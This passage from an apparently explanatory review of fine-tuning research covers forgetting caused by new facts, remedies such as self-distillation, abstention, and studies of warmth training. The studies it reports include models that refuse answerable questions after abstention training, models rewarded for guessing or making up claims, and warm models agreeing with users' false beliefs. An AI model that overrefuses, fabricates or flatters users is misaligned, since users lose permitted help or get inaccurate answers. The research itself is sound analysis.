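Part of this fits interference well. Questions about birth years share most of their wording, so their keys probably overlap even when the names differ. A further experiment with reasoning questions supports this. Training on unknown facts in one task reduced accuracy by 16.6% on questions with similar wording but a different meaning, and by only 6.7% on questions with the same meaning in different words. Bergadena also shares pieces of wording with real names, so the harmful overlap may depend more on wording than on meaning.

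The effect of the known facts is hard to explain with the simple version of this account. In the formula, only the new facts contribute to the disturbance, so it should be the same with or without familiar birth years in the training data. One could extend the account, since known examples produce corrections whenever new ones disturb them, and those corrections would reach other old facts through the same overlap. Habit explains the result more directly. If the model can't recall any of the answers of some type in training, then training reinforces only guessing for that type.

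The same researchers found that as the share of unknown facts rose, the model paid less attention to the person's name, meaning it drew less on the name's tokens when producing the answer. They then penalised changes in the output of the attention layers, which greatly reduced the damage on the affected type and on real-world questions. But on the real-world questions, attention to the names fell further with the penalty than without it, so weaker attention can't be the whole cause.

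In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on invented biographies and then fine-tuned it on new people. Its recall of the old people collapsed within a few hundred steps, while its attention patterns hardly changed. A toy network with no attention layers behaved in much the same way. These results suggest that the forgetting happens in the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately and seem to hold much of a model's factual knowledge.

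### Remedies as tests of the mechanism

If the damage from new facts occurs in particular layers, freezing those layers should prevent it. Kaplan and colleagues tried this with their earlier mixture of known and unknown facts, and compared it with several other remedies. The table gives accuracy at the end of training.

| Training method | Old facts | New facts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 78.0% | 94.6% |
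| Feed-forward layers only | 78.2% | 94.1% |
| Attention layers only | 93.1% | 1.0% |
| Weight decay (pulls all weights towards zero) | 80.4% | 90.9% |
| Penalty on distance from earlier weights | 80.9% | 94.9% |
| Elastic weight consolidation (protects weights that seem important for known facts) | 82.6% | 94.8% |
| LoRA | 83.4% | 94.8% |
| Self-distillation | 90.8% | 93.4% |
| Ordinary SFT without the unknown facts | 95.8% | – |

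Training only the attention layers preserved the old facts, but the model learned almost none of the new ones. It still learned the question format, reaching 94.6% accuracy on the known training facts. This is some evidence against habit as the explanation for forgetting, since the model practised on just as many questions it couldn't answer and still recalled old facts.

Attention layers can store facts too. In the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, training all of the attention layers still let in enough new facts to do harm. Only limiting training to one weight matrix in each attention layer gave the same protection. The harm seems to depend on how much new content the model absorbs, not on where it is stored.

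Self-distillation allows the new facts in and tries to hold everything else still. The model first trains for one epoch on known facts, to learn the format. A frozen copy of it then serves as a "teacher" while training continues on the full mixture, with this loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\frac{\tau^2}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathrm{KL}\Big(\mathrm{softmax}(z_j^{\text{teacher}}/\tau)\;\Big\|\;\mathrm{softmax}(z_j/\tau)\Big)$$

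The first term is the usual SFT loss. In the second, $z_j$ are the model's scores for every next token at position $j$, and softmax turns them into probabilities. KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) is zero when the model's probabilities match the teacher's and grows as they differ more. The weight $\lambda$ was 1, and the temperature $\tau$ was 0.5, which puts more emphasis on the most likely tokens. The penalty is averaged over the examples in each batch.

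With this penalty, accuracy on old facts ended about 2 points below its peak instead of 15, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as it did without the penalty. In the two larger models, accuracy on old facts ended 2 to 3 points below the control fine-tune, compared with 11 to 12 for ordinary SFT.

None of the methods that restrict the weights came close to self-distillation. Stronger elastic weight consolidation raised accuracy on old facts to 86.9%, but the model then learned only 44.4% of the new ones. A possible reason, based on the associative memory, is that a weight penalty limits the size of a change regardless of which old facts it affects, whereas self-distillation limits changes to the answer scores, where the interference appears.

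Two more results from the invented places support this. Applying the penalty only to the teacher's 76 most likely tokens at each position worked as well as applying it to the whole vocabulary, with a loss of about 3 points, compared with about 10 when it was applied to 76 random tokens. Self-distillation also kept the drift in the representations of old names near 5%, the same as with identifiers. However, a habit of guessing would also change the answer scores, so the penalty's success does not by itself show that interference is the cause.

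Marek and colleagues found a similar benefit in a finished chat model. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for describing hardware. Adding a KL penalty on text the model had generated itself almost eliminated the drop in its scores on three tests of science and general knowledge. In a smaller model, they found that LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning and forgot more. LoRA did slightly better in the table above, but it gave little protection against forgetting in either case.

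Kaplan and colleagues report the same pattern for both remedies on Alpaca. Accuracy on old facts ended at 85.2% with self-distillation and 86.0% when they trained only the attention layers, compared with 79.5% with ordinary SFT. These gaps amount to 13 to 15 test questions, so they are suggestive but not firm. A judge preferred the self-distilled model's responses to reference answers 50.5% of the time, compared with 52.3% for the attention-only model, 47.2% for the ordinary SFT model and 38.8% for the original model. Self-distillation's small lead over ordinary SFT means little, because the test had only 200 instructions and the original model's score varied by two points between runs.

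Another option is to remove the unfamiliar claims from the data, although, as seen earlier, this makes the model refuse more often. When Becker and colleagues removed them from the original Open Assistant responses, the share of true claims in the model's biographies rose from 36.0% to 56.2%, but the model refused about half of the requests for biographies, and the number of true claims also fell by about half.

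The right remedy depends on whether the developer wants the model to learn the new facts. Self-distillation suits a company that wants its model to learn a product catalogue. The retailer doesn't want its model to memorise delivery dates from archived chats, because they are no use to the next customer. Self-distillation would let the model go on memorising them, so it makes more sense to remove the dates from the training data or limit which layers train.

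### Erased, or only harder to recall?

A model can store a fact and still fail to produce it. According to *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), such failures account for more than 70% of GPT-5.2's factual errors. Fine-tuning could cause more of these failures without erasing any stored facts.

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested this with a model that had learned facts about 100,000 invented people. They fine-tuned it on 20,000 new people, and within 150 steps its accuracy on questions about the old ones fell from nearly 100% to around 10%. They then briefly retrained it on half of the old people and tested it on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% when they retrained the model from step 150, and to 96% when they retrained the model from the end of fine-tuning. The retraining contained none of the test answers,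 so the model must have kept almost all of them through the fine-tuning.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, explain how facts can disappear and come back. Keys are partly alike, for instance because questions about employers share their wording, so early in fine-tuning the updates for the new facts push all the old representations in the same direction, towards the new answers. This hides the old facts but preserves the differences between them. Each old fact also drifts differently depending on which new keys it overlaps with, and this slower damage accumulates. In a small model trained on facts about invented people, subtracting the shared shift from the answer scores removed the sudden collapse and left only the slow decline.

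Palit and colleagues also tested OLMo 2 1B, an earlier and smaller relative of Olmo 3, on real facts it already knew. When the new facts concerned invented people with random attributes, recall of the old facts collapsed and then partly recovered, although training never included them again. When the new facts were the makers of real products, recall kept declining. Palit and colleagues suggest this happens because the kind of product is a clue to the kind of maker, so the shared shift stays useful and training never reverses it. They then removed the single strongest direction from the update to each weight matrix. This restored most of the old facts in both cases but reduced recall of the new ones, while removing a random direction of the same size made no difference.

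Some of the 15-point loss that Kaplan and colleagues measured may therefore be recoverable, as they acknowledge. Their new facts were about real things, as in the OLMo experiment, where training on facts about products left the old facts hidden. But results from one small model are weak evidence of how much would be recovered.

A hidden fact is no use to the person asking, but it is easier to restore than a lost one. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, the study of invented biographies, trained a model on unknown facts and then finished with known ones, which made up 20% of the data. The model was nearly as accurate as one trained only on known facts, and more accurate than one trained with the same examples mixed in throughout. Accuracy improved even on a type of fact that the final examples left out. A developer who has to train on unfamiliar material could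 therefore end the run with some questions that the model already answers correctly.

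## Does fine-tuning change whether a model admits that it does not know?

A model can give a wrong answer because it has lost a fact or because it never had it. Brief retraining can sometimes restore a lost fact, but retraining on old facts can't teach the retailer's model when today's parcel will arrive. The model should say that it doesn't know, and fine-tuning can make it more or less likely to do so.

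### The blind guess

As mentioned earlier, the idea that a model answers unfamiliar questions in the way its unfamiliar training examples were answered comes from *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. Kang, Wallace and colleagues define what the model learns from those examples as the single distribution of responses that gives the lowest total loss across them:

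$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \in \mathcal{D}_{\text{unf}}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}_{\text{unf}}$ is the set of unfamiliar training examples, $s_i$ is the target response (or the reward function) for example $i$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. $P$ is called a "blind guess" because it does not depend on the question. In SFT, the best $P$ matches how often each target response occurs. If every unfamiliar example has the target "I don't know", the best blind guess is always "I don't know".

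Kang and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 7B, a base model. In one experiment, they fine-tuned it on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with answers A to D. When the target answers to unfamiliar training questions were spread evenly over the four letters, the model's predictions on unfamiliar test questions drifted towards 25% each. When those targets were half B and half C, the predictions drifted towards that split. Both fine-tuned models still favoured the correct letter on familiar questions.

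For TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions, the researchers sampled 12 answers to each question from the model before fine-tuning and called a question unfamiliar if more than six answers were wrong. They then trained three models, each on different targets.

| Training targets | Behaviour as test questions became less familiar |
|---|---|
| The correct answer to every question | More and more wrong answers |
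| "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions, the correct answer for the rest | "I don't know" more and more often |
| The same number of "I don't know" targets, placed at random | Little change in how often it said "I don't know" |

The random placement control shows that training a model to say "I don't know" works only if the phrase is attached to questions the model can't answer. The result also implies that the model has some internal signal of what is unfamiliar, or it could not have learned when to use the phrase.

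Reinforcement learning gave the same pattern. A correct answer scored +2 and a wrong one −3. The models guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also scored −3, and abstained when it scored 0. A random guess among four letters scores 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 on average, which is better than −3 but worse than 0. When abstaining scores 0, answering has the higher expected score only if the chance $p$ of being right satisfies $2p - 3(1-p) > 0$, which means $p$ above 60%. A developer can therefore move this threshold by changing the penalty.

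Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, changed the target responses in a more general set of instruction data. They picked the 2.5% of examples that most affected abstention according to influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affects a chosen behaviour. In one of these examples, the user asks whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know", and the response compares them anyway. Replacing the selected responses with abstentions made four models of 1 to 7 billion parameters abstain on more unanswerable questions, and replacing them with direct answers made the models abstain on fewer. Deleting the same examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects.

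If the retailer deleted the chats that contain delivery dates, the model would not memorise the dates, but it might not learn to reply that it has no access to the order. The retailer could probably teach it to give that reply by rewriting the answers in those chats instead of deleting them.

### Long answers and cautious reward models

Relabelling is harder for long answers, because somebody would have to rewrite each one to leave out only the unfamiliar claims. Reinforcement learning avoids this by having a reward model score whatever the language model writes, but the reward model also guesses when it can't check a claim. If its training data gives high scores to true claims that it can't check, it learns to give high scores to any claim it can't check, and reinforcement learning then rewards the language model for making things up.

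Kang and colleagues therefore trained a "conservative" reward model on text written by Llama 2 7B. The reward model was also built from Llama 2 7B, so the two had the same gaps in their knowledge. On unfamiliar topics, the text was mostly wrong and received low scores, so the reward model learned to score unfamiliar claims low. The standard reward model used for comparison learned from text by GPT-3.5, which has different gaps in its knowledge.

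| Training | True facts in biographies | True facts in plot summaries |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 47% | 45% |
| Reinforcement learning, standard reward model | 53% | 54% |
| Reinforcement learning, conservative reward model | 64% | 80% |

The two reinforcement-learning models stated about the same number of true facts, so the conservative one had a higher share of true claims because it made fewer false ones. This is a better result than filtering the SFT data, which roughly halved the number of true claims in the experiment by Becker and colleagues. However, the same automatic checker supplied the training scores and graded the results, so part of the gain may come from the model learning what the checker scores highly.

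### The hallucination tax

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards usually gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know", so guessing can only raise the model's reward. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) measured how such training affects abstention.

To create maths problems that look normal but have no answer, the researchers had OpenAI's o3-mini alter problems from DeepScaleR, a collection of about 40,000 competition problems. o3-mini could delete a key fact, make one vague, add an impossible condition, ask about something the problem never mentions, or remove the question itself. For example, a problem about the set {1, 2, 3, …, 2015} became one about "the set of some positive integers". Two of the researchers checked a sample of 300 and judged 87% of the alterations to be sound. The team named the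 dataset Synthetic Unanswerable Math (SUM) and added an instruction to every question telling the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know.

After ordinary reinforcement learning on solvable problems, all four models tested abstained less often on unanswerable questions. Their abstention rates were low to begin with, and some fell by more than 80% in relative terms. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for instance, went from abstaining on 30% of unanswerable word problems to 8%.

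Then they replaced 10% of the training problems with SUM problems and rewarded the model for answering "I don't know" to those. The table shows results for ordinary reinforcement learning before each arrow and for the mixed data after it.

| Model | Abstains: unanswerable word problems | Abstains: unanswerable factual questions | Accuracy: school maths (GSM8K) | Accuracy: competition maths (AMC 2023) |
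|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up abstaining far more than it had before any reinforcement learning, so "recovery" understates the change. The smallest model's abstention rate barely changed until SUM made up 30% of its training data. The drops in accuracy were mostly small, and the largest were on a competition with only 40 problems. Using more SUM data lowered accuracy further, and at 50%, Qwen2.5-7B's average on solvable problems fell from about 55% to 45%.

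Shi, Zhao and Song take the results on the factual questions as evidence that the models learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge. I doubt the test can show this, because it contained only unanswerable factual questions, and all the answerable questions in the study were maths. A model that had learned to say "I don't know" to anything outside maths would have scored just as well.

### Which kinds of training reduce abstention

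Not all post-training has this effect. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, used over 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets to test Tülu 3 models, which have a public checkpoint after each stage of post-training. SFT and DPO mostly increased abstention compared with the base model, but the final stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, reduced it.

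The exception was questions that leave out a necessary detail, such as how much of a drug to give a dog whose weight isn't stated. On these questions, abstention dropped sharply during SFT, possibly because the training data had few such examples.

Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, with the chat models they came from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, even on maths and science questions. Their written reasoning often included doubts that did not appear in the final answer.

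### Lost knowledge or a lost habit?

That mismatch suggests that a fine-tuned model may still detect that it can't answer but fail to say so. To look for direct evidence, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions. This made the model much worse at declining unanswerable questions, but probes trained on its internal activations could still separate them from answerable ones at every layer. Probes trained on the original model also worked on the fine-tuned one without adjustment, so fine-tuning had hardly changed how the model represents the difference. When they trained the fine-tuned model on "I don't know" examples, much of its earlier behaviour came back within 60 gradient steps.

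I find this fairly convincing evidence that fine-tuning damaged the habit of abstaining more than the knowledge, but I have two reservations. The probes used questions with false premises, and noticing a false premise is different from noticing a gap in one's own knowledge. Also, a model that had never learned to abstain might learn to in 60 steps too, so fast relearning alone doesn't prove that the model kept anything it had learned before.

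If fine-tuning damages only the habit of admitting ignorance, a small repair might be enough. Shi, Wang and colleagues looked for neurons that fine-tuning had changed a lot and that matter for abstention but little for the new task. They restored these neurons' original weights, then made a small correction so they worked with the rest of the network. The method used 256 examples and no further training, but it requires the original weights. The table compares it with other methods. The "refusal gap" is the refusal rate on unanswerable questions minus the rate on answerable ones, averaged over five tests.

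| Method | Refusal gap | Accuracy on HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 31.1 pp | 30.7% |
| "I don't know" examples mixed into the task data | 5.7 pp | 29.2% |
| SFT on "I don't know" examples afterwards | 33.4 pp | 27.1% |
| The same, followed by DPO | 37.4 pp | 29.0% |
| Restoring selected neurons | 42.6 pp | 30.3% |

Mixing the examples into the task data was the least effective remedy. This failure is hard to see in F1, another common measure, which combines the share of refusals that were right with the share of unanswerable questions refused. On three of the tests, the mixed-data model had an F1 of about 67, well above the unrepaired model. But a model that refuses everything scores 66.7 on a test where half the questions are unanswerable. The mixed-data model's refusal gap on those tests was only 1 to 7 points, so it was probably refusing nearly everything that didn't look like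 its task.

### Declining questions the model can answer

Abstention training needs two error counts, one for abstaining when the model should have answered and one for answering when it should have abstained. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) proposes sorting the test questions by whether the original model got them right. The fine-tuned model should still answer the questions the original got right and abstain on the rest.

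*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) counted both errors on 700 answerable and 300 unanswerable questions about the video game Minecraft. The unanswerable questions were about features added after the cut-off date of the documents supplied to the models. Each model received five passages from the game's wiki and could also use its own knowledge. Two of the models, called Trust-Align, had been trained by preference optimisation to answer only from supplied documents and otherwise abstain.

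| Model | Abstained on unanswerable questions | Attempted answerable questions | Accuracy on all answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct (original) | 35.7% | about 98% | 49.1% |
| Trust-Align 3B | 89.3% | 43.6% | 22.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (original) | 57.0% | about 96% | 57.9% |
| Trust-Align 7B | 89.7% | 42.7% | 24.5% |

Both fine-tuned models declined more than half of the questions they should have answered. Their training rule explains only a little of this, because the passage with the answer was among the five supplied for 91% of the answerable questions. The questions they declined were only slightly harder than average for the original models, which scored 43.2% and 52.4% on them, about six percentage points below their overall accuracy.

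*Abstain-R1* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model that learned to abstain partly through reinforcement learning on the SUM problems. In Thakur and colleagues' test, it abstained on 87.7% of the unanswerable questions and attempted 73.1% of the answerable ones. This was a much better balance, but most of the improvement came from its prompt. With the same prompt, the original model abstained on 75.7% of the unanswerable questions and attempted 75.9% of the answerable ones, so a developer could reasonably try a better prompt before training.

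Even general instruction tuning can make models abstain too readily. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave three commercial models logic problems whose correct answer was always "True" or "False". When they added "Unknown" as an option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time, and accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. Replacing "Unknown" with a random word such as "Cerulean" had nearly the same effect. Small instruction-tuned Gemma 4 models did this more than their base versions, but the difference mostly disappeared in the larger Gemma 4 models.

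When Ling and colleagues removed the extra "Unknown" option and asked again, the models got about 66% of the abandoned problems right. Guessing would give 50%, so if the models either knew an answer or guessed at random, they knew about a third of the answers, and "Unknown" was a fair answer to the other two thirds.

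## Does training a model to be warm make it agree with false beliefs?

People often include a guess in their questions. For example, a customer may write that she's sure her parcel will come tomorrow because she paid for express delivery, when express delivery takes three days. A sycophantic model agrees with her, even if it could have given the correct delivery time.

Companies also like their assistants to sound friendly. Suppose the retailer finds its archived chats too curt and, before training, has another model rewrite every reply in a warmer tone without changing the facts. In the warmth study mentioned earlier, Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether this kind of training changes only a model's manner. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) published a revised version in Nature as *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*.

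### Five models, made warmer

The training data came from ShareGPT, a public collection of about 100,000 conversations that users had with ChatGPT. The researchers filtered out unsafe content, sorted the rest by type (factual, creative, technical, advice, refusals and other) and drew equally from each. This gave 1,617 conversations with 3,667 responses. GPT-4o then rewrote every response as the user's closest friend might have put it, with instructions to keep all the facts, add little, reassure the user and validate their feelings.

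The five chat models they fine-tuned on the result ranged from Llama-8B to GPT-4o. To check that the models became warmer, they used a metric called SocioT Warmth. It uses GPT-2, a small older model, to estimate how much more likely a text $t$ is after a phrase that suggests closeness than after one that suggests distance:

$$\text{warmth}(t) = \log \frac{p(t \mid \text{“My friend said”})}{p(t \mid \text{“The stranger said”})}$$

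The full metric uses several relationships on each side, such as mentor and examiner. Scores rose steeply during the first two epochs and then levelled off, so the researchers tested the models from the end of the second epoch. Human raters also found these models warmer than the originals.

The test questions came from four sources: MedQA (medical exam questions), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), TriviaQA (general knowledge) and Disinfo (conspiracy theories). The models answered in free text, and GPT-4o marked the answers.

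### How large the effect was

Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on Disinfo (5.2 in the preprint) and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The average of 7.43 points given earlier comes from a regression that controlled for task and model. The original models made errors on 4% to 35% of questions, depending on the task, so the average relative increase was about 60%.

The researchers also added sentences about the user's mood, their relationship with the model, or the stakes. The gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user sounded sad and shrank to 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration for the model. Anger and happiness made no clear difference.

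In other versions of the questions, the user stated a false belief. The gap across all of these was 11 points. The preprint's detailed results, averaged over the four tasks, show how much the models differed:

| Accuracy lost after warmth training | Plain question | With a false belief | With sadness | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0.3 pp | 5.2 pp | 13.0 pp | 15.1 pp |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 pp | 13.4 pp | 9.2 pp | 13.9 pp |
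| Qwen-32B | 9.7 pp | 13.2 pp | 20.8 pp | 27.5 pp |
| Llama-70B | 4.8 pp | 4.5 pp | 11.5 pp | 10.2 pp |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 pp | 6.8 pp | 2.3 pp | 6.9 pp |

The abstracts of both versions give the increase in errors as 10 to 30 percentage points, well above the averages. In this table, only Qwen-32B comes near 30, and only when the user both expresses sadness and states a false belief. In the university's press release, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) describe warm chatbots as "up to 30% less accurate", which also turns percentage points into a percentage. The best single figure is the average increase of 7.43 percentage points.

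The average effect of sadness also doesn't hold for every model. Sadness widened the gap for the two Llama models and Qwen-32B, but narrowed it for Mistral-Small and GPT-4o.

### Sycophancy or plain error?

A warm model that gets more questions wrong will also get more of them wrong when the user states a false belief. The 11-point gap therefore can't all be sycophancy. To separate the two, write $e$ for the error rate without a stated belief and $e'$ for the error rate with one. The difference $e' - e$ is the net harm done by the user's belief, because questions that the model gets wrong either way cancel out. Warmth training increased this harm by

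$$(e'_{\text{warm}} - e_{\text{warm}}) - (e'_{\text{orig}} - e_{\text{orig}}) = 10.98 - 7.60 = 3.38 \text{ pp}$$

where 10.98 and 7.60 are the preprint's estimates of the gap between warm and original models with and without a false belief, across all the added contexts. About 70% of the 11 points was there before the user suggested anything.

The study also reports that warm models were about 40% more likely to affirm false beliefs. The original models were wrong on roughly a quarter of the questions that included a false belief, and the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher. That is a relative increase of a little over 40%, which is probably where the figure comes from. If so, the figure includes errors that warm models would make even without the false belief.

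The effect of warmth training on sycophancy differed between models. When a user added a false belief to a plain question, accuracy fell by 3.8 points for the original Qwen-32B and 7.3 for the warm version. For Mistral-Small, it fell by 7.4 points for the original and 5.6 for the warm version. Warmth training made Mistral-Small much less accurate, but not more sycophantic on plain questions.

The 3.38 points may still understate the tendency to agree, because some questions contain a false suggestion. One question in Disinfo, for example, is whether Denver's airport is a secret headquarters with underground bunkers. A model that tends to agree with whatever it reads could get such a question wrong even if the user states no opinion. But this can't explain the largest increase, which was on MedQA, where the task is typically to diagnose a patient from a description.

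### What the controls rule out

A general loss of capability is a poor explanation for the errors. Ibrahim and colleagues tested the models on the MMLU exam and the GSM8K maths problems, and most scores barely changed after fine-tuning. The main exception was Llama-8B, which fell from 63.8% to 55.2% on MMLU. GPT-4o also fell from 84.3% to 82.2%, a small drop but larger than the margin of error. However, the drops on MMLU don't match the drops on plain questions. Llama-8B lost the most on MMLU but almost nothing on plain questions, where Mistral-Small lost 15 points despite no drop on MMLU.

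Refusal rates on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, changed by less than two percentage points in every model, so weakened safeguards are also a poor explanation.

Warm responses were also shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, and shorter answers were somewhat more likely to be wrong. Adjusting for length reduced the average effect only slightly, from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

The most informative control was the cold fine-tune described earlier, which the published version extends to GPT-4o. Across the test conditions, the effect of cold training on error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall, so training on these conversations does not necessarily make a model of this size less accurate.

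The cold models are an imperfect baseline, however. Cold training raised Llama-70B's accuracy on plain questions from 78.3% to 85.4%, so comparing the warm model with the cold one would overstate how much warmth reduces accuracy. For GPT-4o, cold training was less stable, so the researchers had to use a lower learning rate than they did for the warm version. A lower learning rate would limit the loss of accuracy whatever style the model was trained on.

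Finally, they asked for warmth in the system prompt instead of fine-tuning the models. With Qwen-32B, this lowered accuracy by 4 points on plain questions and by 9 points on questions where the user stated a false belief. With Llama-70B, it raised accuracy by 4 points on plain questions and made almost no difference when the user stated a false belief. So a warm tone can lower accuracy without any fine-tuning, but it doesn't always.

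### The rewriting and the grading

These conclusions depend on GPT-4o having changed only the tone of the training data. The researchers compared 50 rewritten messages with the originals by hand. Even if all 50 were faultless, as many as 6% of the full set could still contain altered facts. GPT-4o made the cold data by removing the warmth from the warm versions, so any fact that the warm rewriting had lost or garbled would probably have stayed that way. The cold models did well, which is somewhat reassuring.

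This argument doesn't cover changes that are part of the tone itself. If a warm rewrite turned "that's a common mistake" into "I can see why you'd think that", the cold rewrite may have removed the second phrase. And since the instructions asked for validation, the models were learning to validate users' feelings as well as to sound friendly. The experiment tests both together, so a developer who only wanted contractions and a friendly greeting might see a smaller effect.

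The grading is less of a worry. GPT-4o was told to mark an answer correct if any part of it matched the reference, so friendly padding around a right answer should not have lowered the score. It agreed with two human raters on 90% and 86% of the answers they checked, while the humans agreed with each other on 96%. GPT-4o's disagreements with the raters were more common than the errors that warmth added, but they would distort the result only if they fell mostly on the answers of either the warm or the original models. The published agreement figures don't separate the two.

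Refusals could also have skewed the comparison, because the researchers left them out of the scores on every task except Disinfo. The original Llama models declined about 5% of the medical questions and the warm ones fewer than 1%. If the questions that only the originals declined were hard, the warm Llama models were scored on a harder set. But the warm versions of Mistral-Small and Qwen-32B declined slightly more medical questions than the originals, and these two models had the largest losses on plain questions.

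### The control that was missing

A cold rewrite also changes the style, so the closest control for warm rewriting is to train on the same conversations with the responses unchanged. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues ran this control on three 8-billion-parameter chat models in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026). They rebuilt the ShareGPT dataset at about ten times the size (15,870 conversations) and trained each model once on the unchanged responses and once on warm rewrites. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, with unchanged responses before the slash and warm ones after it.

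| Test | Llama 3.1 | Qwen3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | −9 / −9 | −9 / −6 | −3 / −2 |
| TriviaQA | −2 / −6 | −5 / −9 | −14 / −5 |
| MedQA | −2 / −3 | −3 / −4 | −10 / −9 |

On average, accuracy fell by 6.3 points with the original responses and by 5.9 points with the warm ones. For these models, the conversations themselves lowered accuracy, and making the responses warm did not lower it further.

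This is a serious challenge to the claim that warmth causes the errors, but it doesn't refute the original study. Small models may be easier to damage, as Llama-8B's MMLU score suggested, and neither study trained a larger model on the untouched responses. The tests also differed. TruthfulQA and MedQA were multiple-choice here, and TriviaQA required an exact match, which can count a correct but wordy answer as wrong.

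Most importantly, Shi and colleagues did not test agreement with false beliefs. Their sycophancy test describes a user's views and asks the model to choose an answer to a question about philosophy, politics or language research, and these questions often have no agreed right answer. The original models already sided with the user in 94% to 96% of cases, so the test could hardly detect an increase. The 3.38-point rise in sycophancy implied by Ibrahim and colleagues' data has been neither replicated nor refuted.

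Shi and colleagues blame a mismatch between the training data, which is made up of long chats, and the tests, which are single questions. To check this, they built a second dataset by having GPT-4o write warm responses to 4,803 examples from sources closer to the tests. After training on this dataset, no model's accuracy on the three tests above changed by more than 3 points. That fits their explanation, but the second dataset was also less than a third the size of the first, and each model went through it only once, so the models may have changed less because they trained less.

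The same warm models also scored 9 to 23 points lower on the MASK honesty benchmark, which checks whether a model under pressure contradicts beliefs it states when not under pressure. This is weak evidence, because the test has only 125 questions and training on the untouched ShareGPT responses had changed scores by anywhere from −26 to +32 points. But it suggests that training for warmth reduces honesty, contrary to the paper's title.

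The findings on emotion did not generalize well to the second warm dataset. When Shi and colleagues added emotional sentences to factual questions, the models trained on that dataset did not consistently lose more accuracy than the original models. On medical reasoning, the original Llama model lost 14 points and the warm one lost 4. The original model sometimes responded to a distressed user by recommending crisis support instead of answering.

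Shi and colleagues also question the warmth metric, SocioT Warmth. Given two responses, it picked the one that people found more empathetic only 31% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. This matters less for the main result because Ibrahim and colleagues had human raters confirm that their models were warmer.

### Warmth without the conversations

System prompts can make a model warm without training it, which avoids the dispute about training data. Shi and colleagues gave Llama-8B the same warm prompt that Ibrahim and colleagues had used. The model scored 58% on TruthfulQA and 43% on MedQA, compared with 74% and 55% when the prompt asked for short, accurate answers. Both tests were multiple-choice, so no grader could have penalised the tone. GPT-4o-mini's scores fell by only 1 to 2 points on the same tests. Warmth can therefore reduce accuracy by itself, but how much depends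 heavily on the model.

Reinforcement learning had a similar but milder effect. Shi and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with a reward based mainly on empathy. The model became more empathetic, but its scores on TriviaQA and MASK each fell by about 6 points, while its scores on TruthfulQA and MedQA stayed about the same. This was a single run, with no comparison model trained on a neutral reward.

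Other personas don't all have this effect. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) had 13 models play characters with different personalities, again through prompts. In nine of the models, more agreeable characters were more sycophantic. But most models were less sycophantic when playing a character than without any persona, and in one of them, GPT-OSS 20B, more agreeable characters were less sycophantic.

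If the retailer wants a friendlier assistant, it could limit the warmth to conversations that call for it. Shi and colleagues tried this with their second dataset, for which GPT-4o wrote warm responses to people in distress, professional ones to medical questions and firm ones to users who were mistaken. All three models then disagreed with users more often than before, with Llama's rate rising from 3.7% to 9.6%. But every model still sided with the user more than 90% of the time, even though 703 training examples showed a firm reply.

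## How much training data does it take to change sycophancy?

The amount depends mostly on whether the examples show the model how to answer a mistaken user. When they do, fewer than two thousand can nearly eliminate sycophancy on similar questions. Examples that include no mistaken users can make a model more sycophantic, but in the best-documented case this took tens of thousands of them.

### Examples that address the behaviour

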